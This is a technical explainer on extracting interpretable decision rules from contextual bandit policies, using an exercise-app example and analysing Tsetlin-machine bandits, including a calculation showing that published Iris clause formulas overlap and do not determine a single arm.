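# Extracting interpretable decision rules from learned contextual bandit policies

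## Contextual bandits and logical rules

A contextual bandit is a learning system that repeatedly receives a description of a case, picks one of several actions, and observes the reward for that action but not the rewards the other actions would have produced. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine, and the problem comes from clinical trials, where a doctor who gives a patient one treatment never sees how that patient would have done on another. Bandits now run at commercial scale. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, list deployments at Uber, Expedia and the payments company Adyen, and *Alliance of Stochastic Routing and Reinforcement Fusion for Multi-Model Reasoning* (2026) uses a bandit to choose which of several AI models receives a question.

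A trained bandit usually consists of numerical weights, and people can learn little from reading them about what the system will do with the next case. People can read, argue with and change a logical rule over the features of the case, such as "if it is raining, suggest stretching". Rule extraction is the attempt to express a learned bandit's behaviour as such rules.

### One round of a bandit

Take an exercise app that can do one of three things at a given moment: send a prompt to walk, send a prompt to stretch, or send no message. One round goes like this:

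1. The app observes the *context*, meaning the features of the case that it has before it acts. Here there are two yes-or-no features: whether it is raining, and whether the user was active yesterday.
2. It chooses an *arm*, which is one of the three available actions.
3. It observes the reward of that arm and of no other. Say the reward is 1 if the user moves within the next half hour and leaves notifications switched on, and 0 otherwise.
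4. It updates its reward estimates with the new record and waits for the next context.

HeartSteps, a research app for sedentary adults, is a real system similar to this one. Spruijt-Metz, Marlin and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, describe a version in which a bandit decides five times a day whether to send a walking suggestion. Its context includes location, time of day and weather, and its reward is the step count over the following 30 minutes. It updates its estimates every night. Gazi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)*, report that a third version, now in preparation, will target people's feelings about physical activity instead of their step counts.

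A *policy* is the mapping from a context to an arm, or to probabilities over arms. Write $f^*(x,a)$ for the true average reward of arm $a$ in context $x$, and $\pi^*(x)$ for the arm with the highest true average in that context. If the bandit draws its arm in round $t$ from the probabilities $p_t$, its *regret* over $T$ rounds is

$$\mathrm{Reg}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(f^*(x_t,\pi^*(x_t))-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p_t}\big[f^*(x_t,a)\big]\Big),$$

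the reward it gave up by not always playing the best arm for the context. Where a walk prompt works 60% of the time and a stretch prompt 50%, each stretch prompt adds 0.1 to the sum. Seraj, Sharma and Granmo (2022), in *Tsetlin Machine for Solving Contextual Bandit Problems*, instead measure regret against the best policy in some class. The difference matters once the class is small: a bandit can have no regret against the best two-question tree and still lose to a policy that no such tree can express.

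The formula takes the contexts as they come. That separates a bandit from reinforcement learning in the wider sense, where the learner also tries to steer which situations it meets next. (The feature "active yesterday" already strains this assumption, since yesterday's prompt may have had something to do with it.)

### Exploration

The *greedy choice* is the arm with the highest estimated reward for the context. Foster and Rakhlin show that always playing it can fail, even with two arms and no context. In their example, one arm always gives a reward of 1/2. The other is better on average, giving 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. Suppose a greedy learner starts by trying each arm once. With probability 1/4, the better arm gives 0 on its only trial. Its estimate is then 0, so the learner never plays it again and loses 1/4 on average in every later round. Seeing both rewards in each round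 would soon correct the estimate, but a bandit learner sees only the reward of the arm it plays. It therefore needs *exploration*, which means sometimes choosing an arm partly to learn about its reward.

*Epsilon-greedy* plays the greedy choice with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise draws uniformly at random from all arms. It is simple but rather wasteful, because it keeps trying arms even after hundreds of records have shown them to be bad.

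*Upper-confidence-bound* (UCB) methods add a bonus to each arm's estimate, which is large when there is little data on that arm, and play the arm with the highest total. LinUCB, a widely used contextual version, models reward as a linear function of the features and gives a large bonus to combinations of context and arm unlike those already observed. *Alliance of Stochastic Routing and Reinforcement Fusion for Multi-Model Reasoning* points out that the bonus is deterministic given the data, so the same context can keep producing the same arm.

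*Thompson sampling* plays each arm with the probability that it is the best one, given the data so far. The algorithm randomly draws one plausible set of reward estimates and plays the arm with the highest estimate. HeartSteps uses a Bayesian form of this. Seraj and colleagues get a similar effect by resampling each arm's past records with replacement in every round and fitting a new model to the resample.

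For bandits without contexts, Foster and Rakhlin prove that the regret of UCB grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$ at worst, while their upper bound for epsilon-greedy grows as $T^{2/3}$. The deployments at Uber, Adyen and Expedia involve a newer scheme, inverse gap weighting, which gives an arm less probability the further its estimated reward is below the highest estimate.

### What a rule can describe

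Suppose the exercise app meets a dry day and a user who was inactive yesterday, and its records give these numbers:

| Arm | Estimated reward | UCB bonus | Total | Probability under epsilon-greedy, $\varepsilon=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk prompt | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 93.3% |
| Stretch prompt | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 3.3% |
| No message | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 3.3% |

In this round, a walk prompt has an estimated reward of 0.60 and is the greedy choice. If the app runs UCB, however, it plays a stretch prompt, because the stretch prompt's upper confidence bound of 0.70 is higher than the walk prompt's 0.65. A rule that begins "not raining and not active yesterday" could therefore describe the estimated reward, the greedy choice, or the arm actually played.

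The estimate, the greedy choice and the played arm also don't always change together. Adding 0.2 to every estimate in the table leaves the greedy choice the same, so rules that capture the greedy choice perfectly may carry no information about how well any prompt works. Lowering the walk estimate from 0.60 to 0.49 changes the greedy choice to stretching, even though a model of the rewards that was off by 0.11 might be considered decent.

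Many disputes about whether extracted rules are faithful come from confusing these objects. Under epsilon-greedy with the numbers above, rules that always reproduce the greedy choice still disagree with the app's log in about one round in fifteen, so someone who checks them against the log will find mistakes that a check against the estimates would not.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) separates an agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour, and the agent's predictions of those outcomes, and argues that earlier work often left it unclear which of these an explanation was about. Their conference paper, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), gives an example using Shapley values, which divide a number among the features that produced it. When applied to an agent's value function,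 which estimates future reward, they explained the function's predictions but had no relation to how the agent behaved. A bandit needs a slightly different division. Its estimated reward is a prediction and the arm it plays is behaviour, but its greedy choice, the arm it would play if it stopped exploring, falls between the two.

### Literals, clauses, lists and trees

A *literal* is a yes-or-no feature or its negation, so $n$ features give $2n$ literals. A *clause* joins literals with AND, as in "NOT raining AND active yesterday", and is true when all of its literals are true. A formula in *disjunctive normal form* (DNF) joins clauses with OR, and is true when at least one clause is true. In *Learning Decision Lists*, Rivest (1987) calls literals joined by AND a "term" and uses "clause" for literals joined by OR. But Seraj and colleagues use "clause" for the AND form, which is the sense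 to remember for bandits.

A *decision tree* asks one yes-or-no question at each branching point and gives an answer at each leaf. Here is one for the exercise app:

```
raining?
├─ yes: stretch
└─ no:  active yesterday?
        ├─ yes: no message
        └─ no:  walk
```

Rivest gives the recipe for turning a tree into DNF: write one AND for each leaf that carries the answer in question. With three arms, that makes one formula per arm:

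- stretch: raining
- no message: NOT raining AND active yesterday
- walk: NOT raining AND NOT active yesterday

Each formula has a single clause because each arm has a single leaf. If two leaves ended in "stretch", its formula would have two clauses joined by OR. Two features allow four contexts, few enough to check them all:

| Raining | Active yesterday | Stretch formula | No-message formula | Walk formula |
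|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | true | false | false |
| yes | no | true | false | false |
| no | yes | false | true | false |
| no | no | false | false | true |

Exactly one formula is true in each row. A tree guarantees this because each context follows one path to one leaf. Rule sets in general need a default answer for cases that no rule covers, and *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) includes one in its definition. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) observes that a tree never uses the default.

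A *decision list* is a chain of "if, else if, else" clauses. The first clause whose condition is true determines the answer, and the last has no condition, so there is always an answer. The app's policy becomes "if raining, stretch; else if active yesterday, no message; else walk". This is shorter than the DNFs, but its meaning depends partly on the order of the clauses. On its own, "if active yesterday, no message" is false on rainy days. If that clause and "if raining, stretch" were unordered rules, both would apply on a rainy day after an active one, and somebody would have to supply a tie-break. The same conflict can occur when a program learns a separate formula for each arm, as the Tsetlin machines of Seraj and colleagues do.

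Trees, lists and DNF can all express any policy over yes-or-no features if their length is unlimited, so the choice among them depends on size. Rivest proves that lists with at most $k$ literals per clause can express everything that trees of depth $k$ can, and more. Trees handle overlapping rules badly, as *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) points out for one-shot treatment assignment. Suppose the app should suggest stretching when "raining AND at work" or "active yesterday AND evening" is true. In DNF, this takes two clauses and four literals. A tree for the same condition needs a depth of four, because on a rainy day away from work it must still test yesterday's activity and the time of day, and it must repeat those two tests on the dry branch.

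### Turning numbers into yes-or-no features

*Binarization* turns a numerical context feature into yes-or-no bits by comparing it with thresholds. Before HeartSteps considers a reminder to get up and move, it uses a hand-written rule to check whether the tracker has counted fewer than 150 steps in the previous 40 minutes. Adding a second threshold at 500 would turn the step count into two bits, "at least 150" and "at least 500". A count of 90 gives no and no, 320 gives yes and no, and 800 gives yes and yes. The clause "at least 150 AND NOT at least 500" is true only for counts from 150 to 499.

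Rules cannot distinguish between contexts that share the same bits. Suppose the bandit switches from a walk prompt to no message at 400 steps. Every rule over these two bits treats 320 and 450 steps alike, so it gets one of them wrong. This error comes from encoding the contexts as bits, so a better rule learner cannot remove it.

In practice, cuts are fairly coarse. Seraj and colleagues reduce each pixel of a handwritten digit to one bit, with a cut at 75, and allow at most four to ten bits per feature on the other datasets they binarize. *ArborEnum* (2026) describes the common method as using a few thresholds, often at quantiles of the data, and cites work that uses three per feature.

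*Optimal Classification Trees for Continuous Feature Data Using Dynamic Programming with Branch-and-Bound* (2025) measured how much accuracy ordinary classification trees of depth three at most lose when their thresholds are restricted to quantiles. On a dataset of beans, trees restricted to ten quantile thresholds per feature reached 84.6% accuracy, and trees free to use any threshold reached 86.8%. Allowing every threshold through binarization would have taken 211,343 yes-or-no features instead of 160. On a smaller dataset, Bank, the gap was half a percentage point. These losses are modest, but they may not carry over to bandits, because the trees were predicting labels and a bandit may switch arms at a point where no quantile falls.

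### Where rules come from and what they are for

One way to get rules is to build the learner out of them. Seraj and colleagues use Tsetlin machines, which learn clauses directly, so the formulas are available as soon as training ends. Another way is *distillation*, which trains a simpler model to reproduce the outputs of one that already works. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, take a reinforcement-learning policy already converted to decision-tree rules and prune it through auditable edits, re-running the policy to measure how each candidate edit affects performance.

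Rules can also be learned without inspecting the original policy, from *logged data*: recorded contexts, chosen arms, rewards and, ideally, the probability with which the system chose each arm. (HeartSteps saves that probability at every decision.) Most of the methods come from work on one-shot treatment assignment. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) describes policy trees, which are selected by exhaustive search for the reward they would earn as policies rather than for how well they predict outcomes. *Counterfactual Optimal Action Trees (COAT)* (2026) builds its tree from a small set of non-overlapping candidate rules. A tree learned this way can earn more reward than the policy that produced the log by choosing different arms, which also makes it a poor description of that policy.

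Whether a mismatch between the rules and the policy matters depends on how the rules are used. Someone checking a policy is looking for contexts where it acts oddly, such as sending walk prompts in a storm, so the rules must match its actual choices in those contexts. For editing, changes to the rules must reach the system that acts. Deleting a clause from a distilled copy has no effect if the original neural network still chooses the arms. If the rules replace the policy, a mismatch matters only where it reduces reward.

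## Learning clauses inside the bandit with Tsetlin machines

Distillation leaves two models, the original and the copy, which can disagree. A bandit can avoid this if its reward model is built out of clauses from the start. Seraj and colleagues did so with the Tsetlin machine, a classifier that learns clauses over yes-or-no features. They knew of no earlier contextual bandit that learned its arm choices as logical formulas.

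The Tsetlin machine is built from a simple learning automaton that M. L. Tsetlin devised in the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Granmo (2018), in *The Tsetlin Machine*, showed how thousands of these automata could together form clauses. Each automaton is a bandit learner with two arms and no context, so the Tsetlin bandit is a contextual bandit made of simpler bandits.

### From automata to votes

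A Tsetlin automaton decides whether to include one literal in one clause. Its state is an integer from 1 to $2N$. It excludes the literal in states 1 to $N$ and includes it in states $N+1$ to $2N$. A reward moves the state one step away from the middle, which makes the current choice harder to reverse. A penalty moves the state one step toward the middle, and enough penalties reverse the choice. With $N=4$, two penalties move an automaton from state 6, where it includes the literal, to state 4, where it excludes the literal.

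Each clause has one automaton per literal, so a context with $n$ features needs $2n$ automata per clause. The exercise app needs four, for "raining", "active yesterday" and their negations. If the automata for "NOT raining" and "active yesterday" are above state $N$ and the other two are not, the clause is "NOT raining AND active yesterday". Sometimes all the automata exclude their literals, which leaves the clause empty. In *Extending the Tsetlin Machine With Integer-Weighted Clauses for Increased Interpretability*, Abeyrathna, Granmo and Goodwin (2020) count an empty clause as true during training, so it can pick up literals, and as false during prediction.

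Half of the clauses have positive polarity, which means that they vote for the answer 1 when they are true. The other half have negative polarity and vote for 0. The *vote sum* is the difference:

$$v(x)=\sum_{j\ \text{positive}} C_j(x)-\sum_{j\ \text{negative}} C_j(x),$$

where $C_j(x)$ is 1 if clause $j$ is true in context $x$ and 0 otherwise. The machine answers 1 if $v(x)\ge 0$.

Suppose the app has a machine that predicts whether sending no message will be rewarded. Its two positive clauses are both "NOT raining AND active yesterday", and its negative clauses are "raining" and "NOT active yesterday". On a dry day after an active one, the vote sum is 2. On a rainy day after an inactive one, it is −2, and in the two remaining contexts it is −1.

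Granmo's basic design joined the clauses with OR, which made it a plain DNF formula. He replaced the OR with a sum to make the machine more robust to noise. A positive clause that is true therefore no longer determines the output by itself, because negative clauses can outvote it.

### The feedback rules

Training takes one record at a time, consisting of a context $x$ and a target $y$ that is 1 or 0. In the bandit, $y$ is the reward. For each clause, the algorithm first makes a random draw to decide whether to update it at all. Seraj and colleagues define the voting error as $T-v$ when $y=1$ and $T+v$ when $y=0$, where $T$ is a number the user sets. The probability of an update is the voting error divided by $2T$:

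$$P(\text{update})=\begin{cases}\dfrac{T-v}{2T} & \text{if } y=1,\\[2mm] \dfrac{T+v}{2T} & \text{if } y=0.\end{cases}$$

Granmo's formula first clips $v$ to the range from $-T$ to $T$, which keeps the update probability between 0 and 1. An update becomes less likely as the votes more strongly favour the right answer.

If the draw selects a clause, its polarity and the target determine the type of feedback. Positive clauses get Type I feedback when $y=1$ and Type II when $y=0$. For negative clauses the types swap. The algorithm then goes through the clause's automata one at a time:

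| Feedback | Condition | Probability | Change of state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type Ia | clause true and literal true | $(s-1)/s$ | up by 1 |
| Type Ib | clause false or literal false | $1/s$ | down by 1 |
| Type II | clause true and literal false | 1 | up by 1 |

Up means toward including the literal, and $s$ is a second number that the user sets. In all other cases the state stays where it is. (An option that Granmo calls boosting raises the Type Ia probability to 1.)

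Type Ia feedback makes a matching clause more like the current context by adding literals that are true in it. Type Ib feedback removes literals so that a clause that has become too specific can match more contexts again. Type II feedback corrects a clause that was true when it should have been false. It pushes literals that are false in the current context toward inclusion, and the clause becomes false in that context as soon as one is included.

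### Updates by hand

Early in training, three of the four clauses in the no-message machine with $N=4$, $s=4$ and $T=2$ contain "raining", so they are false on every dry day. The fourth is a positive clause, "NOT raining AND NOT active yesterday".

Next, on a dry day after an active one, the app sends no message and gets a reward of 1. All four clauses are false, so $v=0$ and each has a probability of $(2-0)/4=1/2$ of being updated. If the positive clause about dry, inactive days is selected, it gets Type I feedback. Because the clause is false, each of its four automata moves down with probability 1/4. The automaton for "NOT active yesterday" is in state 5, so one step down removes that literal from the clause. No other possible move would change the clause. The probability that this record shortens it to "NOT raining" is therefore $1/2\times 1/4=1/8$.

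Suppose this happens and the next record has the same context and reward. The shortened clause is true, so $v=1$ and the update probability drops to $(2-1)/4=1/4$. If the draw selects the clause, the automata for the two true literals, "NOT raining" and "active yesterday", each move up with probability 3/4. The other two each move down with probability 1/4. "Active yesterday" is in state 4, so one step up adds it to the clause. The clause becomes "NOT raining AND active yesterday" with probability $1/4\times 3/4=3/16$.

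These are the states in one possible run, in which only the moves shown took place:

| Literal | True in this context? | Start | After first record | After second record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| raining | no | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| active yesterday | yes | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| NOT raining | yes | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| NOT active yesterday | no | 5 | 4 | 4 |

A failure can lead to the same clause. Suppose the second record is instead a dry day after an inactive one, on which the app sends no message and gets a reward of 0. The clause "NOT raining" is true there, so it voted for the wrong answer. With $v=1$ and $y=0$, it receives Type II feedback with probability $(2+1)/4=3/4$. "Raining" and "active yesterday" are both false, so this feedback moves both automata up with certainty. "Raining" goes from 2 to 3 and stays out of the clause, while "active yesterday" goes from 4 to 5 and enters. The clause therefore becomes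 "NOT raining AND active yesterday" with probability 3/4, four times the probability after a success.

Type II feedback can add a literal to a clause whether or not it is relevant. If the app had twenty more features, every literal that was false that day and in state 4 would also have entered the clause. Type Ib feedback would then have to remove the useless ones over many later records, which is one reason learned clauses can be long.

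### What *s*, *T* and the weights control

Larger values of $s$ allow longer clauses about rarer situations. Suppose a literal is already in a positive clause, and the clause is true in a share $q$ of the rewarded records. The literal is true whenever the clause is, so Type Ia feedback pushes its automaton up at a rate of $q(s-1)/s$, while Type Ib pushes it down at a rate of $(1-q)/s$. These rates are equal when $q=1/s$, so the literal tends to stay in as long as the clause matches more than $1/s$ of the rewarded records, which is a quarter for $s=4$ and an eighth for $s=8$. This threshold is approximate because the calculation leaves out Type II feedback and the way the update probability varies with $v$.

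$T$ limits how many votes the machine devotes to one pattern. Once the vote sum for a rewarded context reaches $T$, the update probability is zero, so records of that kind no longer change any clause. Clauses that do not yet match that context remain available for other patterns. Without this limit, most clauses might converge on the most frequent pattern.

Seraj and colleagues also give each clause an integer weight, a scheme they take from Abeyrathna and colleagues. A clause with weight 3 contributes three votes, as if the machine held three copies of it. The weight goes up by 1 when a true clause gets Type I feedback and down by 1 when a true clause gets Type II, but never below 0, where the clause is switched off. A false clause keeps its weight. In the example, the first record would leave the weight unchanged, the second success would raise it, and the failure would lower it. Accurate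 clauses end up with high weights and can decide cases almost alone, while inaccurate ones have to agree with each other to have much effect. (An earlier preprint by Seraj and colleagues has no weights, and describes odd-numbered clauses as voting for 0, where the conference version has them voting for 1.)

The weights are important in the bandit, although they are described as an add-on. On the Iris flower data, for example, each machine had 1,200 clauses and $T$ was 1,000. Only 600 of the clauses were positive, so without weights the vote sum could never have reached $T$, and feedback on rewarded records would never have stopped.

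Abeyrathna and colleagues introduced weights to make the rules shorter. Over five classification datasets, the weighted machine used on average 6.5 times fewer literals than the plain machine. One dataset describes 250 companies in 18 bits each, and the task is to predict bankruptcy. The weighted machine needed 379 literals for its best score, against 3,622 for the plain machine. In one run with ten clauses, they could reduce the whole model to a single condition, which predicts bankruptcy if a company's competitiveness is rated negative. But small machines were unreliable. With two clauses, the weighted machine averaged 65% accuracy over 50 trials. With 100 clauses, it averaged 99.6% but contained 148 literals, which is a lot for a person to read given that one condition is nearly enough to make the prediction.

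### From a vote sum to a reward estimate

A bandit has to compare arms, but yes-or-no answers from each arm's machine can't rank two arms whose machines both answer 1. Seraj and colleagues choose the arm with the highest "probability of success", but their pseudocode does not define how to compute this probability from the votes. Elsewhere they state that they choose the arm with the largest vote sum when $T$ is greater than 1.

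Helin, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in the Tsetlin Machine*, supply the missing link. Let $p$ be the true probability that $y=1$ in context $x$. A positive clause gets Type I feedback with probability $\tfrac12(1-v/T)\,p$ and Type II feedback with probability $\tfrac12(1+v/T)(1-p)$. Type I tends to raise the vote sum and Type II tends to lower it. The sum should settle where the two are equal, which gives

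$$v=T(2p-1), \qquad\text{or}\qquad p=\tfrac12\left(1+\frac{v}{T}\right).$$

With $T=1000$ and the app's earlier estimates of 0.60 for a walk prompt, 0.50 for a stretch prompt and 0.30 for no message, the vote sums would settle near 200, 0 and −400. The walk and stretch machines would both output 1, since a vote sum of 0 is enough for that output, but the walk prompt would have the larger sum. As long as all the machines share $T$, choosing the largest vote sum is the same as choosing the highest estimated probability.

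Helin and colleagues tested the formula on simulated data. When they trained a machine on 100 copies of one three-bit pattern, with 11 levels of noise in the target, the scores were close to the true probabilities. They then used all eight three-bit patterns, with probabilities from 0 to 1. The average vote sums now shifted with $s$, but the patterns stayed in the right order. This is encouraging for a bandit, but their test ranked contexts within one machine, while a bandit ranks the scores of several machines, each trained on different records.

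In their image experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the machine was right 65% of the time, yet the winning class's score usually indicated high certainty. A person who read an arm's raw score as its chance of reward could therefore be badly misled. They corrected for this overconfidence by dividing each winning score by the sum of the scores for all ten classes. The division doesn't change which class wins, so the greedy choice would stay the same.

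They also found that scores stay near 0.5 in regions with no training data, whereas the neural network they compared became confident there. In a bandit, an arm with a score of 0.5 for lack of data would beat an arm known to succeed 30% of the time, so even greedy selection might try unfamiliar arms. This is speculative for the machines of Seraj and colleagues, because this experiment used $s=1.1$, their bandit experiments used 5 or 8, and scores outside the data tended to rise with larger $s$.

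### One machine per arm

The bandit first binarizes the context. Each arm has its own Tsetlin machine, trained only on the rounds in which the bandit played that arm, so the machine for stretch prompts never learns from a walk prompt's reward.

The epsilon-greedy version uses a small, fixed $\varepsilon$. Every machine scores the context, and the arm with the best score is the greedy choice. The observed reward becomes the target $y$, and the played arm's machine learns from the new record.

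Thompson sampling is harder, because it needs a random draw from the plausible reward models, and a Tsetlin machine does not come with a probability distribution over models. Seraj and colleagues imitate the draw by resampling, a method they adapt from the TreeBootstrap algorithm for decision trees. In every round:

1. The algorithm observes the context.
2. For each arm, it draws a new dataset from that arm's past records, with replacement and of the same size as the original.
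3. It fits a Tsetlin machine to each resampled dataset.
4. It plays the arm whose machine gives the highest probability of success, and adds the new record to that arm's data.

Resampling makes an arm's estimated success rate vary more when the arm has few records. If an arm has three records from similar contexts, two successes and one failure, a resample contains three successes with probability 8/27, or about 30%, and three failures with probability 1/27. With 200 successes and 100 failures, nearly every resample has a success rate within six percentage points of two thirds, so the policy explores less.

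Resampling imitates Thompson sampling least well when an arm has little data. If an arm has one record and its reward was 0, every resample consists of that same record. Proper Thompson sampling would still give the arm a fair chance of being chosen, but a learner that relies on resampling alone would abandon the better arm after one bad trial, as the greedy learner does. Random starting states and random feedback add some variation between fits, which may be enough to make the learner try the arm again, but Seraj and colleagues do not measure how often this happens.

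Refitting also takes a lot of computation. The bandit gains one record per round, so in round $t$ the algorithm trains on $t-1$ resampled records across all the arms. Over 1,000 rounds this comes to 499,500 training examples, even with a single pass per fit, whereas the epsilon-greedy version could use only 1,000. The machines are large, too. For handwritten digits, each had 5,000 clauses over 784 pixels, or 7.84 million automata per arm. And since the algorithm fits new machines every round, the clauses used to choose an arm in one round are not used in the next.

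### Reward on nine datasets

Seraj and colleagues compared both versions with LinUCB, TreeBootstrap, logistic regression and a neural network on nine datasets. Seven are classification tasks recast as bandits. Each label becomes an arm, and the reward is 1 for the correct label and 0 otherwise. These seven cover Iris flowers, breast cancer diagnosis, handwritten digits (MNIST), occupations in census data (Adult), forest cover (Covertype), space-shuttle data (Statlog) and an artificial logic problem. The artificial problem has 12 input bits, and its answer is an exclusive-or that is flipped in 40% of cases.

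The other two datasets imitate recommendation, one with MovieLens ratings for ten films and the other with simulated clicks on articles. Most users rate few films, so Seraj and colleagues filled in the missing ratings by matrix factorization, which describes each user and each film by ten numbers and predicts a rating from their product. The user's ten numbers served as the context. Choosing the film with the highest predicted rating gave a reward of 1, and choosing any other film gave 0.

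In runs of 1,000 or 2,000 rounds, the Thompson sampling version earned the highest mean reward on eight of the nine datasets, and LinUCB did on the ninth, Covertype. Seraj and colleagues describe the epsilon-greedy version only as competitive.

The eight wins are good evidence that clauses can drive a working bandit, but weaker evidence that they beat the alternatives. Each curve is an average over 10 runs with no error bars, so readers cannot tell which wins are larger than the differences between runs. The neural network and logistic regression also explored only by epsilon-greedy, so the Tsetlin machine with Thompson sampling may have beaten them because of its clauses or because of its better exploration. It is fairer to compare the Thompson sampling version with TreeBootstrap, since both resample, and the epsilon-greedy Tsetlin machine with the epsilon-greedy neural network. In the second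 comparison, the Tsetlin machine was "competitive".

The tasks were also easier than many real bandit problems. In every dataset, including the recommendation one, exactly one arm is right in each round and the others earn nothing. For the films, the right arm is a fixed function of the ten context numbers, because the same factorization produced both. Rewards in the exercise app are noisier, since a walk prompt works 60% of the time and a stretch prompt works 50%. Of the datasets, only the artificial logic problem has comparable noise built in. Some of the datasets are also very small. Iris describes 150 flowers, so a run of 1,000 rounds must repeat them, which gives a learner that can memorize them an advantage over a linear one.

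Seraj and colleagues do not prove a regret bound and leave it to future work. *Scalable Bayesian Network Structure Learning Using Tsetlin Machine* cites studies showing that Tsetlin machines converge to the correct logical operations after training, but a regret bound would also have to account for records that the bandit selected itself and for arms that get few records because their early clauses were wrong.

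### How much binarization costs

Because the machine takes only bits as input, Seraj and colleagues tested whether a poor choice of bits would worsen the results. They reran both versions of the bandit on the seven datasets that needed thresholds on numerical features, with the maximum number of bits per feature set to 4, 8, 10 or 16. They concluded that the learner is robust to the choice.

This fits the modest losses from restricting classification trees to quantile thresholds. It doesn't show that very coarse features are harmless, since the lowest cap was four bits and many hand-written rules use a single cut. The test also measured only reward. Two machines with different thresholds could earn the same reward with quite different clauses, which would matter to someone who wants to read the rules.

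### Work since 2022

Little work on bandits has followed the 2022 paper. *Scalable Bayesian Network Structure Learning Using Tsetlin Machine* (2025) lists contextual bandits among the machine's applications and cites only that paper for them. None of the 19 papers in the programme of the *2025 International Symposium on the Tsetlin Machine* has bandits or reinforcement learning in its title.

The closest related work is in reinforcement learning. In *Off-policy and on-policy reinforcement learning with the Tsetlin machine*, Rahimi Gorji and Granmo (2023) used a Tsetlin machine with numerical output to estimate future reward in small grid worlds. When it learned from its own evolving behaviour, it was much slower than a neural network, but training it on several steps of reward at a time removed the difference.

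Rahimi Gorji and Granmo also had to make the automata shallower. A standard automaton uses 8 bits of memory, which gives 128 states on each side, so one at the far end needs 128 steps in the other direction before it changes its choice. In reinforcement learning, where early estimates are mostly wrong, they found that 7 or 8 bits delayed learning by orders of magnitude, so they used 3 to 5. Seraj and colleagues used 8 or 10 bits, but their contexts and rewards came from fixed datasets, so there was less to unlearn, and the Thompson version starts afresh every round. An epsilon-greedy Tsetlin bandit would probably adapt slowly if its users' habits changed over time, and its clauses would keep describing the old habits for a while.

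Refitting has become faster. *torchtsetlin* (Thambawita, Halvorsen and Granmo, 2026) rebuilds the Tsetlin machine in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks. On all but the two smallest of ten benchmarks, it trains 2.4 to 10.9 times faster than one existing library and 10.3 to 81.2 times faster than another, on the same graphics processor and with the same accuracy. The package covers classification, regression, images and segmentation. Its listed variants don't include a bandit, so anyone who wants one still has to write the loop that resamples the records, refits the machines and picks an arm.

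## Do the published Tsetlin clauses determine the arm?

The published clauses do not determine the arm on either of the two datasets for which Seraj and colleagues print them. They join each arm's clauses into one DNF formula and explain that a reader can find the arm by plugging in the bits of a context, because the bandit selects an arm if its formula is true. But on Iris, two or three formulas are true for almost every combination of bits, and on the simulated articles, many combinations make none of them true.

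### The Iris formulas

The Iris task has three arms, one per species, and four flower measurements with at most four bits each, which gives the 16 bits $x_1$ to $x_{16}$. With a bar for NOT, $\lor$ for OR, and literals side by side for AND, the formulas are:

$$\begin{aligned}
A_1 &= x_3\lor x_{10}\lor x_{14}\lor x_{15}\\[1mm]
A_2 &= \bar x_1\lor x_8\lor \bar x_9\lor x_{12}\lor\bar x_{13}\lor\bar x_{14}\lor x_{16}\\
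&\quad\lor x_2\bar x_4x_5x_6\bar x_7x_{10}x_{11}x_{15}\;\lor\; x_3\bar x_4x_5\bar x_7x_{10}x_{11}x_{15}\\[1mm]
A_3 &= \bar x_{10}\lor\bar x_{11}\lor\bar x_{15}\lor x_4\bar x_{12}\bar x_{16}\\
&\quad\lor x_1x_2x_3x_5\bar x_8x_9\bar x_{12}x_{13}x_{14}\bar x_{16}
\end{aligned}$$

If $A_1$ is false, then $x_{10}$ and $x_{14}$ are both 0. $A_2$ is then true because it contains $\bar x_{14}$, and $A_3$ is true because it contains $\bar x_{10}$. So neither $A_2$ nor $A_3$ is ever the only true formula. Someone who broke ties at random would choose correctly at most half the time for two of the three species.

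$A_1$ can be the only true formula, but rarely. The count is an original calculation from the printed formulas, not a result that Seraj and colleagues report:

1. $A_2$ is false only if all its one-literal clauses are false, so $x_1$, $x_9$, $x_{13}$ and $x_{14}$ must be 1, and $x_8$, $x_{12}$ and $x_{16}$ must be 0.
2. $A_3$ is false only if $x_{10}$, $x_{11}$ and $x_{15}$ are 1. Since $x_{12}$ and $x_{16}$ are already 0, $x_4$ must be 0 as well.
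3. That fixes eleven bits and makes $A_1$ true. The other five, $x_2$, $x_3$, $x_5$, $x_6$ and $x_7$, have 32 settings. The clauses that could still be true all need $x_5=1$, so the 16 settings with $x_5=0$ qualify.
4. With $x_5=1$ and $x_7=1$, the only condition is that $x_2$ and $x_3$ are not both 1, which 6 of 8 settings meet. With $x_5=1$ and $x_7=0$, $x_3$ must be 0, and $x_2$ and $x_6$ must not both be 1. Three of 8 settings meet this.

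The total is $16+6+3=25$ patterns out of $2^{16}=65{,}536$. Similar counting gives the other rows:

| True formulas | All patterns of 16 bits | Patterns possible with rising cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 only | 25 | 8 |
| Arms 1 and 2 | 7,139 | 84 |
| Arms 1 and 3 | 482 | 85 |
| Arms 2 and 3 | 4,096 | 60 |
| All three | 53,794 | 388 |
| Total | 65,536 | 625 |

We include the last column because threshold coding makes most patterns impossible, since no petal is both longer than a high cut-off and shorter than a low one. Four cut-offs divide a measurement into five ranges, so four measurements allow at most $5^4=625$ patterns. The column assumes that $x_1$ to $x_4$ belong to one measurement, $x_5$ to $x_8$ to the next, and so on, with cut-offs in rising order. If the order were falling, $A_1$ would never be the only true formula, since that requires $x_1=1$ and $x_4=0$. Seraj and colleagues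 don't say how the bits map to flower measurements, so readers can't tell which order is right. Real flowers also cluster in some patterns, so the column's figures are not frequencies. The argument about arms 2 and 3 holds under any coding.

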